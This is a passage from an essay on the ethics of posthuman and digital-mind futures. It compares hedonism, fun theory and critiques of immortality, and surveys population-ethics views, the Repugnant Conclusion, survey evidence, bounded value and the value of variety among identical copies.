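The comparison is still weaker than it looks, because growing up changes what people want as well as what they understand. An adult might value love partly because they have come to need it. Heroin users also know a pleasure that the rest of us can't imagine, and some would say that we don't know what we are missing, but we don't take their word for it because the drug has affected their judgement as well as their experience. There are no posthumans to ask yet, and their praise for posthuman life would be open to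 the same doubt.

Rubin (2009), a critic of transhumanism, adds that enhancement could change the meaning of familiar aims in ways we cannot now comprehend. If posthuman "music" shared only a name with ours, we could not infer its value from our love of music. Bostrom could answer that the changes would come in small steps, and that the person could judge each one by the standards she already had. That would help her judge the early steps, but a long series of acceptable changes can lead to a result she would have hated at the start.

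Bostrom's other analogy avoids these problems because it doesn't rely on anyone's testimony. A tribe has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon, and suggests that so much land probably contains great riches. Similarly, posthuman capacities would allow vastly more kinds of life than human ones, so there is little reason to suppose that the best lives are all within our range.

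If the larger set of possible lives includes all the human ones, its best member must be at least as good as the best human life. But the larger set may also include bad lives, so the argument supports only Bostrom's modest claim that some posthuman lives would be very good. It gives little evidence about how good a typical one would be. It also assumes that every human life would remain possible after enhancement, which would be false if some goods depend on human limits.

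### Gradients of bliss

Pearce's "gradients of bliss" are a middle way between hedonium and ordinary life. People would feel no pain, and differences in pleasure would guide them instead. Even a posthuman's worst moments would be richer than our best. A scientist whose theory failed would feel slightly less wonderful, which would give them a reason to look for a better theory.

He thinks uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, because a mind that feels equally good whatever happens gets no guidance from its feelings. Orgasmic bliss also isn't about anything, so he expects evolution to select against beings who felt it all day. Beings on gradients of bliss could keep their values and friendships and look after the universe indefinitely. He still thinks classical utilitarians seem committed to hedonium in the end. His compromise would be an island of beings on gradients of bliss, surrounded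 by a universe of utilitronium.

One doubt about Pearce's proposal is whether a dip that feels better than anything in human life could matter enough to the person having it. Bostrom gives some reason to think it could, noting that feelings which would consume us needn't consume a differently built mind. The proposal also settles how life would feel but not what people would do with it. Someone living on gradients of bliss could spend a million years sorting pebbles, feeling slightly more ecstatic with every pebble in the right pile.

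### Fun theory

In *The Fun Theory Sequence*, a series of essays written in 2008 and 2009, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered what people would do in a utopia. He was dissatisfied with utopias in which nobody would want to live. Many of them promise an end to work, but people who have finished a good game usually want another. He concluded that a good future should contain better challenges rather than none.

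Yudkowsky also argued that people need novelty, in the form of problems that keep teaching them something of a new kind. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an uploaded man edits his own mind so that he loves carpentry, and fills a warehouse with more than 160,000 table legs. Each leg is new, but after the first few there is nothing left to learn. Since a mind of fixed size would eventually run out of lessons it could absorb, Yudkowsky argued that minds would have to grow. He also worried about futures in which people live alongside vastly superior intelligences. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live in comfort while machines make the decisions that matter, and Yudkowsky thought this was a loss for the humans.

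A hedonist will say that boredom is just an unpleasant feeling, and that the carpenter has got rid of it. Yudkowsky regards boredom as part of what we value, and would refuse to have it removed. This gives him a reason not to become the carpenter, but it doesn't show that the carpenter, who wouldn't want to change either, has a bad life. An objective-list theorist can say that the carpenter's life is bad because he has stopped learning. A preference theorist who counts every desire has to say that his life is going very well.

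### Life without need, effort or death

Some philosophers think that even a challenging posthuman life would lose something essential. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams discussed a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has been 42 for three hundred years, thanks to an elixir, and has become cold and bored. Williams argued that anyone who wants to live forever faces a dilemma. If their character stays the same, they will eventually have done everything that could interest them. If it changes enough to keep life fresh, the person who enjoys the later centuries may be too different from who they are now for that enjoyment to fulfil their present hopes.

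Walter Glannon made a related argument that the links of memory and intention that make someone the same person couldn't last beyond about 200 years. Bostrom replies in his essay that he can easily imagine projects lasting many centuries, and that better memory would help people remember their earlier lives. Adults remember almost nothing of infancy, yet nobody thinks it bad for babies to grow up. He accepts that a very long life would have to include mental growth to avoid repeating itself, so in effect he chooses the second half of Williams's dilemma and denies that it is so bad.

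The dilemma matters less when comparing whole futures than when one person is deciding whether to drink the elixir. Posthumans could live for a thousand years and stop when they had had enough. Their civilisation could also be full of good lives even if nobody remained the same person throughout.

Martha Nussbaum's essay "Transcending Humanity", from her 1990 book *Love's Knowledge*, starts with Odysseus, who turns down Calypso's offer of an ageless, immortal life and sails home to his wife. Nussbaum suggests that readers want him to refuse, because much of what we admire makes sense only for beings with limits. A runner's achievement depends on what is difficult for a human body, and gods who cannot die have little occasion for courage. She doesn't object to people becoming better within the basic conditions of human life. If she is right, posthuman lives lack some human goods, even if they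 offer a wider range of goods overall.

Her argument works best against perfect invulnerability, which Bostrom's posthumans wouldn't have. A healthy woman of 170 can still lose a friend or waste a decade on a false theory. Bostrom says posthumans can take on harder challenges if the old ones become too easy, and someone who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg may still enjoy a folk song. Courage is also probably not worth the dangers that call for it. We admire doctors who risk infection in an epidemic, but nobody would prolong the epidemic to give them a chance to be brave.

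Bostrom considers a harder case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where technology is so advanced that nothing requires human effort. Machines do all the jobs, and much of what people do in their spare time loses its point as well. People don't need to exercise if a pill makes them fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge straight into their brains, and a robot might even be a better parent than they are.

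His answer begins with pleasure, which needs no further purpose. People could also do things for their own sake and have experiences worth having for their content, such as a deep understanding of something beautiful. They could set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some tasks would still require a particular person. For example, a machine can't keep up a family ceremony for you if your grandmother hoped that you would do it. The *Letter* hints at this when it calls imperfection a way of honouring the wishes of the past.

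Some people will find golf a poor substitute for work that others depend on. A surgeon's work matters because her patients would otherwise die, and no self-imposed rule can give a game that kind of importance. Losing such work would be a real loss, but it would happen because nobody needed surgery. The same loss would occur in common-sense utopia, where people have abundance and technology keeps advancing, so the worry about meaning gives little reason to prefer a human-scale future to a posthuman one. It counts much more strongly against the hedonium universe, where nobody has any purposes.

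### Ranking the three futures

An invented example shows how much the total welfare from the same resources depends on the theory of welfare used. In it, the resources that support one person in common-sense utopia could instead support 100 posthumans or 10,000 hedonium circuits. Each human scores 1 for pleasure, 1 for other objective goods and 1 for satisfied desires. Each posthuman scores 2 on each measure, and each circuit scores 2 for pleasure and 0 for the rest. The table shows the totals.

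| Theory of welfare | Common-sense utopia | Posthuman civilisation | Hedonium universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Preference theory | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Objective list, pleasure and other goods added | 2 | 400 | 20,000 |
| Objective list, pleasure and other goods multiplied | 1 | 400 | 0 |

Someone who believes in goods besides pleasure may still not rank the posthuman civilisation first. With these numbers, an objective-list theorist who adds goods together would prefer the posthumans only if pleasure had less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

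Hedonium's score of zero under preference theory might not hold. If engineers gave each circuit a single desire, to go on feeling as it does, and if such an easily satisfied desire counted as much as a posthuman's desires, hedonium would rank first under this theory too.

Common-sense utopia ranks last or next to last in every row, but its rank depends on the resources each posthuman needs. If each posthuman needed 100 times a human's resources instead of a hundredth, the posthuman civilisation would rank below common-sense utopia on all four versions. This is more likely for biological posthumans than for digital ones.

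## Whether more good lives make a better future

Adding up welfare across a whole civilisation favours large populations, but a greater total may not make a better future. Most population axiologies rank a future of digital minds above common-sense utopia when the digital minds are both more numerous and better off, but they disagree when the larger population is worse off.

Suppose welfare runs from −100 for the worst life to +100 for the best, and a life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Compare three futures:

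- Common-sense utopia has 10¹¹ people at welfare 90.
- A modest digital civilisation has 10²⁰ minds at welfare 10.
- A meagre digital civilisation has 10²⁰ minds at welfare 1, so their lives are barely worth living.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives simple formulas for three of the main views, where n is the number of members in a population and w is their average welfare. The total view ranks futures by n × w, the sum of welfare, and the average view ranks them by w. A critical-level view ranks them by n × (w − c), where c is the level of welfare a life must exceed for adding it to improve the world. In the table, c is 5.

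| View | Utopia | Modest civilisation | Meagre civilisation | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 × 10¹² | 10²¹ | 10²⁰ | Modest, meagre, utopia |
| Average | 90 | 10 | 1 | Utopia, modest, meagre |
| Critical level of 5 | 8.5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10²⁰ | −4 × 10²⁰ | Modest, utopia, meagre |
| Person-affecting | – | – | – | None is better |

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. Most defenders of the view deny that anyone gains by coming into existence, since a person who never existed would not have been worse off. So if the people alive today would do equally well whichever future followed them, none of the three futures is better than the others, or better than having no descendants.

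Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views: each extra good life adds value, but less than the one before. The simplest version multiplies average welfare by a number that rises with population and then levels off. If this multiplier is n/(n + 10¹¹), where n is the population, the three futures score 45, 10 and 1, and utopia comes first. If it is n/(n + 10¹²), utopia's score drops to about 8 and the modest civilisation comes first. The ranking therefore depends on the population at which the multiplier levels off, and it is hard to see what could settle that.

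### Adding lives one step at a time

The best argument for counting new lives adapts a puzzle from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and doesn't assume the total view.

1. Start with common-sense utopia, 10¹¹ people at welfare 90.
2. Add 10²⁰ digital minds at welfare 9 in distant galaxies. They are glad to be alive, and nobody in utopia loses anything. This doesn't seem to make the world worse.
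3. Now move everyone to welfare 10. The humans lose a great deal, but total welfare rises, average welfare rises and inequality disappears. This seems to make the world better.
4. The result is the modest civilisation, plus a comparatively tiny number of extra people. So it is better than utopia.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that we can rank all these outcomes consistently. The second step fails on the average view because the new minds lower the average. It holds on a critical-level view with c at 5 because 9 is above the critical level.

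The same argument works with much worse lives, which is a problem for the total view. If we add 10²⁰ minds at 0.9 instead of 9, then move everyone to 1, the meagre civilisation comes out better than utopia. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas define it as the claim that, for any population at one positive level of welfare, a large enough population at any lower positive level is better.

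### Replies to the Repugnant Conclusion

Many people take this conclusion as proof that the total view is false. One reply is that we can't imagine 10²⁰ of anything, so we react without taking into account the number that the conclusion depends on. In research on a bias called scope insensitivity, people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000 birds as to help 200,000.

Another reply is that people picture a life barely worth living as a bad life. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). They told 622 Americans that a person at zero on a happiness scale feels neither good nor bad. When they checked later, 159 participants got this wrong, and 96 of those thought a person at zero would feel extremely unhappy. Anyone who makes that mistake will think the total view recommends a universe of misery. But philosophers who understand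 the scale also find the conclusion repugnant, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

Defenders of the total view also point out that its rivals have implications at least as bad. If ten people are in agony at −100, then on the average view, adding an eleventh at −90 makes things better. On a critical-level view with the level set at 5, the meagre civilisation is worth −4 × 10²⁰, while a universe of 10¹⁸ people in agony at −100 is worth about −10²⁰. The universe of agony therefore counts as better than the meagre civilisation, in which everyone has a life worth living.

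Critical-level views have a further difficulty with digital minds, because it may be unclear where one life ends and another begins. Suppose each mind in the modest civilisation is really a series of ten short-lived minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. The total is still 10²¹, but the critical-level value changes from 5 × 10²⁰ to −4 × 10²¹. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about minds that run for one task and are then shut down. On a critical-level view, a future full of happy but very brief lives might be worse than a future with no lives.

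The Repugnant Conclusion could become a practical question for a civilisation that designs its own inhabitants. If tiny minds with barely worthwhile lives produced the most welfare per unit of resources, the total view would imply that the civilisation should fill the universe with them.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the opposing view in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, a childless couple who could have had a happy child have done nothing regrettable, and neither has a civilisation that leaves the galaxies empty.

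John Broome gave the name "intuition of neutrality" to the idea that adding people with good lives makes the world neither better nor worse, and he showed how hard it is to turn into a theory. Suppose that "neutral" means "equally good". Then adding 10²⁰ minds at welfare 10 leaves the universe exactly as good as it would be without them, and so does adding the same minds at welfare 1. The two larger universes must therefore be equally good, even though every one of the added minds would be better off at welfare 10.

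Someone could answer that a world with the extra minds isn't comparable to a world without them, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the view too permissive. Suppose settling the galaxy would shorten every living person's life by a year. The loss is bad and the new minds are neutral, yet if the overall outcome is incomparable with staying on Earth, we can't say that it is worse.

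Few people are neutral about creating miserable people. The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have moral reason not to create a miserable person, but no moral reason to create someone merely because she would be happy. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first joining these claims, in 1967. Defenders have to explain why future misery counts against creating a life when future happiness doesn't count in favour. Pointing out that a happy person who never exists misses nothing doesn't explain this, because a miserable person who never exists isn't spared anything either.

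A strict asymmetry may also imply too much. If only unhappy lives count, any future with some unhappy people seems worse than extinction, including common-sense utopia if even a few of its inhabitants were miserable. Philosophers disagree about whether the asymmetry implies this.

### The non-identity problem

Person-affecting views also face Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose an engineer has enough hardware for one mind and can run either Ann, at welfare 10, or Beth, at welfare 90. Running Ann doesn't harm her, since she is glad to exist and would otherwise have had no life, and it doesn't harm Beth, who never exists. So a simple person-affecting view implies that running Ann is no worse than running Beth, because it is worse for no one. But most people think Beth would have been the better choice.

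The same problem affects any policy that changes who comes into existence, which includes nearly every decision about the far future. If the engineer were choosing which of two galaxies of minds to create, a simple person-affecting view would provide no objection to choosing the one where every mind has the poorer kind of life.

Frick (2020), in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, tries to solve both problems together. He argues that philosophers are wrong to treat well-being as something to promote, and that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. On his view, we have reason to ensure that if a person exists, her life goes well. We satisfy this condition by creating a happy person or by creating nobody, but violate it by creating a miserable person.

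Promises work in much the same way. I have reason to keep any promise I make, but no reason to make promises just so that I can keep them. The comparison with Ann and Beth is different because someone will exist either way, so the engineer should choose the one who would live better. Applied to the three futures, this approach gives a reason to prefer 10²⁰ minds at 10 to 10²⁰ minds at 1, but no reason to create either population.

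Critics have attacked several parts of this theory. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies offered for the asymmetry fail, and denies that Frick's conclusion follows from the idea that we should help people for their own sake. The post *Against Conditional Beneficence* accuses Frick of equivocating over "state-regarding reasons", which he introduces as reasons to bring valuable things into existence. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise the account, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

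None of this shows that the asymmetry is false, and philosophers are still trying to explain it. Aaron himself offered a new joint explanation of the two puzzles a year later, in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023). Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. On this view, suffering in a new life gives us a requiring reason against creating it. Happiness gives us only a permitting reason, but that can make it acceptable to create a mostly happy person who will sometimes suffer. This avoids the slide towards extinction without obliging anyone to have children.

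Pummer's theory is about reasons for acting, so a person could accept it and still think that a galaxy of happy minds would make the world better. Frick's view is harder to combine with that belief, because if welfare isn't something to promote, the fact that a larger future would contain more of it gives nobody a reason to bring that future about.

### What people say when asked

Philosophers often describe neutrality about happy lives as intuitive. Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants to test whether other people agree. The experiments mostly used scales from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference. The table shows some of the average answers. In the last two rows, the first figure comes from people told to answer quickly and the second from people told to reflect.

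| Question | Average answer | What participants favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Add one person at +100 to a million neutral people? | 5.06 | Adding them |
| Add one person at −100 to a million neutral people? | 3.08 | Not adding them |
| 1,000 or 10,000 equally happy people? | 5.12 | The larger population |
| 1 billion or 10 billion equally happy people? | 3.71 | The smaller population |
| 4,000 people at 60, or 6,000 at 40? | 2.35 | The higher average |
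| 1,000 people at 100, or 100,000 at 90? | 4.79, 5.04 | The larger population |
| 1,000 people at 100, or a billion at 50? | 2.91, 3.55 | The smaller population |

The first two answers count against neutrality. Participants thought that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. This held in a second experiment, whether the world started out empty or already contained ten billion people.

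In other experiments, though, participants gave suffering more weight. When happy people felt as if they were falling in love and unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured, participants wanted about 75 per cent of a population to be happy before they thought its existence was better than its non-existence. When Caviola and colleagues specified that happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense, the figure fell to about 61 per cent, and the most common answer was 51. Part of the difference may therefore arise because people assume torture is more intense than love.

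The results don't support the total view either. Participants preferred a thousand blissful people to a billion quite happy ones, so they would probably prefer common-sense utopia to 10²⁰ minds at welfare 10. But some of their judgements are hard to defend. On average, they thought a population of 1,000 people at −100 would be better with another 1,000 at −90, which means they approved of creating a thousand people in near-total misery to improve an average. Participants who had to think carefully gave somewhat more weight to total welfare, though most still gave average welfare a good deal of weight.

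Arithmetic mistakes may explain some of this. Only 47 per cent of participants recognised that 4,000 people at 60 and 6,000 at 40 have the same total, but the pattern was the same among those who did. Worries about crowding may also have affected the answers, even though participants had to accept that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources.

Reinstein, summarising two evaluations of the research for The Unjournal, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up. The wording of the question matters. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another survey in which people wanted about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The ratio in the love and torture experiment was three to one. The experiments are good evidence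 that neutrality isn't simply common sense, but people's answers are too inconsistent to show which axiology is right.

### Everyone else in the universe

The average view may not escape arguments based on enormous numbers, because the average has to include everyone, not only the people in the future we are considering. Tarsney and Thomas use the term "background population" for those whose existence doesn't depend on our choices, including past humans and animals, and perhaps distant aliens.

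Suppose the background population has N members with average welfare c. Adding n people with average welfare w changes the overall average by n(w − c)/(n + N). If N is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends almost entirely on n(w − c). A critical-level view uses this same formula, with c as the critical level. Variable-value views converge on the same result, because they behave like the average view once a population is large enough.

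The background doesn't have to be very large to change the ranking of our three futures. If its average welfare is zero, the average view ranks the modest civilisation above utopia once the background contains more than about 800 billion individuals, and the meagre civilisation above utopia once it contains more than about nine trillion. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that roughly 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, which they regard as very conservative. If we count each mammal for less because of its smaller cortex and shorter life, the figure is still about 23 trillion, above both thresholds. So the average view, which many people adopt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, would rank 10²⁰ barely worthwhile lives above utopia because of the mammals that lived before us.

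The answer also depends on the background population. Tarsney and Thomas think its average welfare is close to zero if it consists mainly of small animals, but they say the average is unpredictable if it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations. If there are 10²³ aliens with an average welfare of 20, adding minds with a welfare of 10 lowers the average, so the average view ranks utopia first. If the background average is below zero, the average view can favour creating lives that aren't worth living, provided they are less bad than that average.

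It's odd that the value of our future would depend on how aliens are doing, and others could exploit this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view, while everyone in Andromeda accepts the total view. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. We would then have to treat zero as our critical level and act as the Andromedans do.

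An averagist could avoid all this by counting only those whom her actions might affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that she would no longer be trying to make the world better, only the part in her own future. Her view could also lead people who share it to work against each other. In their example, one planner creates a person with a bad life because that will lead a later planner with the same view to create three people at welfare 5 instead of one at 6. Both planners would have preferred the three people and a neutral life in place of the bad one, but neither can bring that about alone.

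The restriction may not even help. On their estimate, perhaps 10¹³ wild mammals will live over the next century, and most of our choices will hardly affect how many live at each level of welfare. If the mammals' average welfare is zero and each counts as one individual, there are just enough of them to rank the meagre civilisation above utopia.

Tarsney and Thomas also show how this affects the importance of survival. They compare creating 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2 with raising ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. On the average view, the first is about twice as valuable as the second if there is no background population. It is 4,000 times as valuable with a background population of 10¹³ at welfare zero, and 40 million times as valuable with one of 10²⁰.

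These results weaken the average view as a defence of the human-scale future. They don't affect critical-level views, whose critical level is already fixed. Tarsney and Thomas leave person-affecting views for later research. Anyone who wants to deny that vast numbers of new happy lives matter has a better chance with a person-affecting view than with the average view.

### Value that grows with resources

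On the total view, value grows in direct proportion to the number of lives at a given level of welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a broader group of linear views, on which the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation controls. On these views, at a large enough scale, each region of space contributes to value independently of what happens elsewhere. A happy planet in one galaxy is then worth just as much if another galaxy already has a billion happy planets, though people who care about variety would disagree.

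Twenty billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the available value, and common-sense utopia would achieve far less.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be much better than almost all others, just as a few best-sellers far outsell almost all other books. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Human brains are all fairly similar, so the intensity of experience could vary far more among designed minds. On a linear view, even a universe full of free and happy beings might therefore achieve only a small share of its potential. A posthuman civilisation could fall short for the same reason that a utopia could.

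An alternative is that value has an upper bound, so each further galaxy would add less as a civilisation grows. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if this bound applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably a tiny part of what is already there. A short enough stretch of a curve is almost straight, so, as with averages, value would still be roughly proportional to resources within the range we can affect.

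The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Then common-sense utopia might already achieve, say, 80 per cent of the possible value, and filling every reachable galaxy with flourishing minds could add at most the remaining 20 per cent. This requires a low limit, because a very high one would again make value almost linear over the range we can reach.

These bounded views have a serious technical problem. If one option gives us at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of overall goodness, and a better chance of reaching some, we should surely prefer it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that bounded views can favor the other option, because they rank options by how much humanity adds, not by how good the universe ends up. The views also differ over whether to limit goods and bads separately, which matters most if the future contains a lot of suffering.

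### A one in 100,000 chance of the best future

Bounded views remain attractive because linear views favour alarming gambles. For example, linear views rank a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above the certainty of common-sense utopia. Even if the near-best future is only the modest civilisation in our example, the gamble has an expected total of 10¹⁶, more than a thousand times utopia's 9 × 10¹². On the total view, any chance better than about one in 110 million would be worth taking.

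The odds worth accepting become absurdly long when the whole reachable universe is at stake. Twenty billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each contain 2 × 10²¹ stars. If an average star in the best future were worth only as much as an entire utopia, a one in 10²¹ chance of that future would still be worth more than a guaranteed utopia.

The gamble is horrifying partly because it would almost certainly kill everyone now alive. If all of us would live out our lives in comfort either way, and only our descendants were at stake, the choice would seem less monstrous. But many people would still refuse to give up a hundred billion wonderfully happy people for a future that almost certainly won't happen.

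Refusing to gamble on tiny chances of enormous prizes also creates problems. Suppose someone is offered a series of trades, each of which makes the prize 50 per cent larger but cuts the chance of winning it by a tenth. Each trade looks reasonable, especially the first, which only lowers the chance from 100 to 90 per cent. But after 110 trades, the chance is below 0.001 per cent and the prize is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as large, which the reachable universe might still be able to provide. Someone who accepts every trade but prefers the original prize to the final gamble has inconsistent preferences. To avoid this while still rejecting the gamble, she must turn down a trade that closely resembles the one she just accepted. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas discuss this kind of paradox in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024).

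On a bounded view, which puts an upper limit on how valuable a future can be, a decision-maker should eventually stop gambling on better futures, but the view can make her too cautious. If a guaranteed utopia achieves 99.9 per cent of the greatest possible value, she should reject a 99.8 per cent chance of any better future when the alternative outcome is worth nothing, however many more people would flourish in the better future.

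She could also accept the total view about which futures are better but reject the rule that we should always maximise expected value. The modest civilisation would then be better than utopia if both were certain, but she wouldn't have to risk utopia for a remote chance of the modest civilisation. She would need another rule for decisions under risk, though, and Tarsney and Thomas say there isn't yet an unproblematic or widely accepted one.

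Someone can therefore reject the gamble and still think that the larger future is better. She can even think that a human-scale future loses most of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by the gambles worth taking, so if she turns down a 0.001 per cent chance of the best future, she need only accept that utopia has at least 0.001 per cent of the best future's value. If she thought utopia had at least half that value, she would also have to turn down a coin-flip between the best future and extinction.

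## Identical copies and the value of variety

The hedonium universe runs one pleasant experience an enormous number of times, and the total view counts every run. That would be a mistake if running the same mind twice produced only one experience. Even if it produced two, the second might be worth less than the first.

### One experience or two

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom and in the same conscious state. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that there are two experiences "Duplication" and the view that there is only one "Unification". He leaves open whether there would be one person or two.

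Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by pointing to what would follow from Unification. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. Torturing someone would also be harmless if an exact copy of her brain state already existed elsewhere. Bostrom thinks such copies may really exist, because the universe is quite likely infinite, and chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Under Unification, nobody in such a universe could cause any pain or pleasure.

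Unification would also make it hard to learn from experience. In an infinite universe, some observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin, and others are deceived in some way and measure it as 3.1. We trust the 2.7 reading because, if it were correct, far more observers would get it than would get 3.1. But under Unification each possible experience counts only once, so the two readings would be equally common whatever the true temperature was.

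The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) defends Unification by imagining two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving exactly the same stimulation. Surgeons swap matching parts until all the matter has changed places. If you started at one end, you finish at the other, yet there was no moment when you moved. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we call yours.

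According to Closer To Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism*, Zuboff thinks an experience is like a novel rather than a copy of a novel, so repeating it doesn't produce a second experience. But a novel is an abstract pattern, while a headache happens at a particular time, so defenders of Unification need a reason to treat them alike.

Some people find extra copies hard to care about. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks readers to imagine learning that humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies. *Population ethics and the value of variety* suggests that 100 identical copies of our universe wouldn't seem to matter much more than one. The intuition is weaker when the copies are bad. If each simulation contained a torture chamber, closing 99 of them would still seem worthwhile, though Unification implies it would achieve nothing.

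Duplicating a mind raises the question of what counts as a second copy. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other. He holds that there are two minds once each half can compute independently, but that doubling each component doesn't create a second mind if the signals rejoin after every step. If the insulation leaks at random, he suggests, there might be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78. A fraction of a pain would feel exactly like a whole one, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it than when two people do.

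This matters for hedonium because Bostrom's pleasure-maximising AI in *Superintelligence* saves resources by letting many minds share most of their machinery. If separate experiences require independent circuits, some of that sharing would reduce the number of experiences as well as the resources used.

### Why identical lives come out best

Even if every copy has its own experience, a universe of copies may seem impoverished. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of equal size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very different but excellent lives, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is a perfect copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but almost every existing population axiology implies that Homogeneity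 is better. He calls this the monoculture problem.

The proof uses two principles:

- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for someone and worse for nobody, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains just a gardener at welfare 90, a composer at 95 and a mathematician at 100.

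1. Raise the gardener and the composer to 100 without changing what kind of lives they lead. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto this new world is better than Variety.
2. Compare the new world with Homogeneity, which contains three copies of the mathematician at 100. Both worlds have three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

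The same steps work for any number of people. They don't depend on the total view, since Homogeneity also has the higher average and is perfectly equal. A theory based only on levels of welfare must either rank Homogeneity higher or treat the two worlds as incomparable. Someone could object to the first step if gardening, say, can never be as good as mathematics. But the argument only requires that we can judge how good the middle world would be, even if no one could bring it about.

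The choice has had little practical importance so far, because attempts to impose uniformity on human societies have usually made people worse off. Digital minds could change that, because a civilisation could search for the design that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it perfectly, as many times as its hardware allowed. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* guesses that running an existing mind again could also take 10,000 times fewer resources than running a new one, because the hardware already holds the data that defines it.

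But the best life may not be one that can be copied without the other people in it. A commenter on Forethought's announcement of the view points out that if everyone is a copy of the mathematician, then her supposed friends, the gardener and the composer, don't exist. On an objective-list or preference theory, that makes her life worse. A civilisation could avoid this by copying whole communities. A commenter on MacAskill's later replies to critics doubts that copying an improved Earth repeatedly would be obviously worse than a more varied future. This suggests that monoculture repels people partly because they imagine isolated or narrow lives.

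### Explaining the preference away

MacAskill considers two ways to explain the preference for Variety without assuming that variety is good in itself. One is that variety is useful because people with different talents and interests discover more and learn from one another, so we may have mistaken a means for an end. The other is that we don't know what is valuable, and a varied future is more likely to contain some of it, just as an investor might spread her money across many companies because she doesn't know which will succeed.

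He accepts that variety is useful and that we should sometimes hedge, but says Homogeneity still seems worse to him after he allows for both. Introspection can't easily show whether he values variety for itself, because a habit of valuing it as a means would feel much the same. Some readers of the draft didn't share his intuition and thought Homogeneity was obviously the better world.

### Four arguments for variety

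In his first argument, MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or creative insight far more wonderful than anything humans have felt. A second moment would take the same resources to produce and be very slightly better. A civilisation therefore repeats the second moment almost endlessly, and the first never happens. He regards the absence of the first as a tremendous loss.

A commenter on *The Saturation View: some responses*, a LessWrong post containing MacAskill's later replies to critics, argues that the usefulness of new experiences could also explain this feeling. The commenter imagines choosing between two experiences with no memory of having had either, and would choose the better one every time. Most of us can share MacAskill's regret about the missing moment, but it's hard to say whether we regret it because the universe is worse without it or because we would like to experience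 it ourselves.

His second argument is that most people want variety within their own lives. If offered an extremely long life, they would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. Some utilitarians judge outcomes by imagining that one person lives through every life in turn. If that person would want variety, perhaps the universe should contain variety too.

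But this method of judging outcomes can also favour uniformity. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* notes that if people value keeping the same religion throughout their lives, the method implies that it's better for different people to share a religion. One life also differs from many because a person who repeats a day after losing her memory may regret the loss of a continuing story, while 11 people who happen to be identical have lost no such story. Another commenter asks whether we should rescue 11 identical people or 10 different ones, and points out that the 11 could fairly say there is one more of them.

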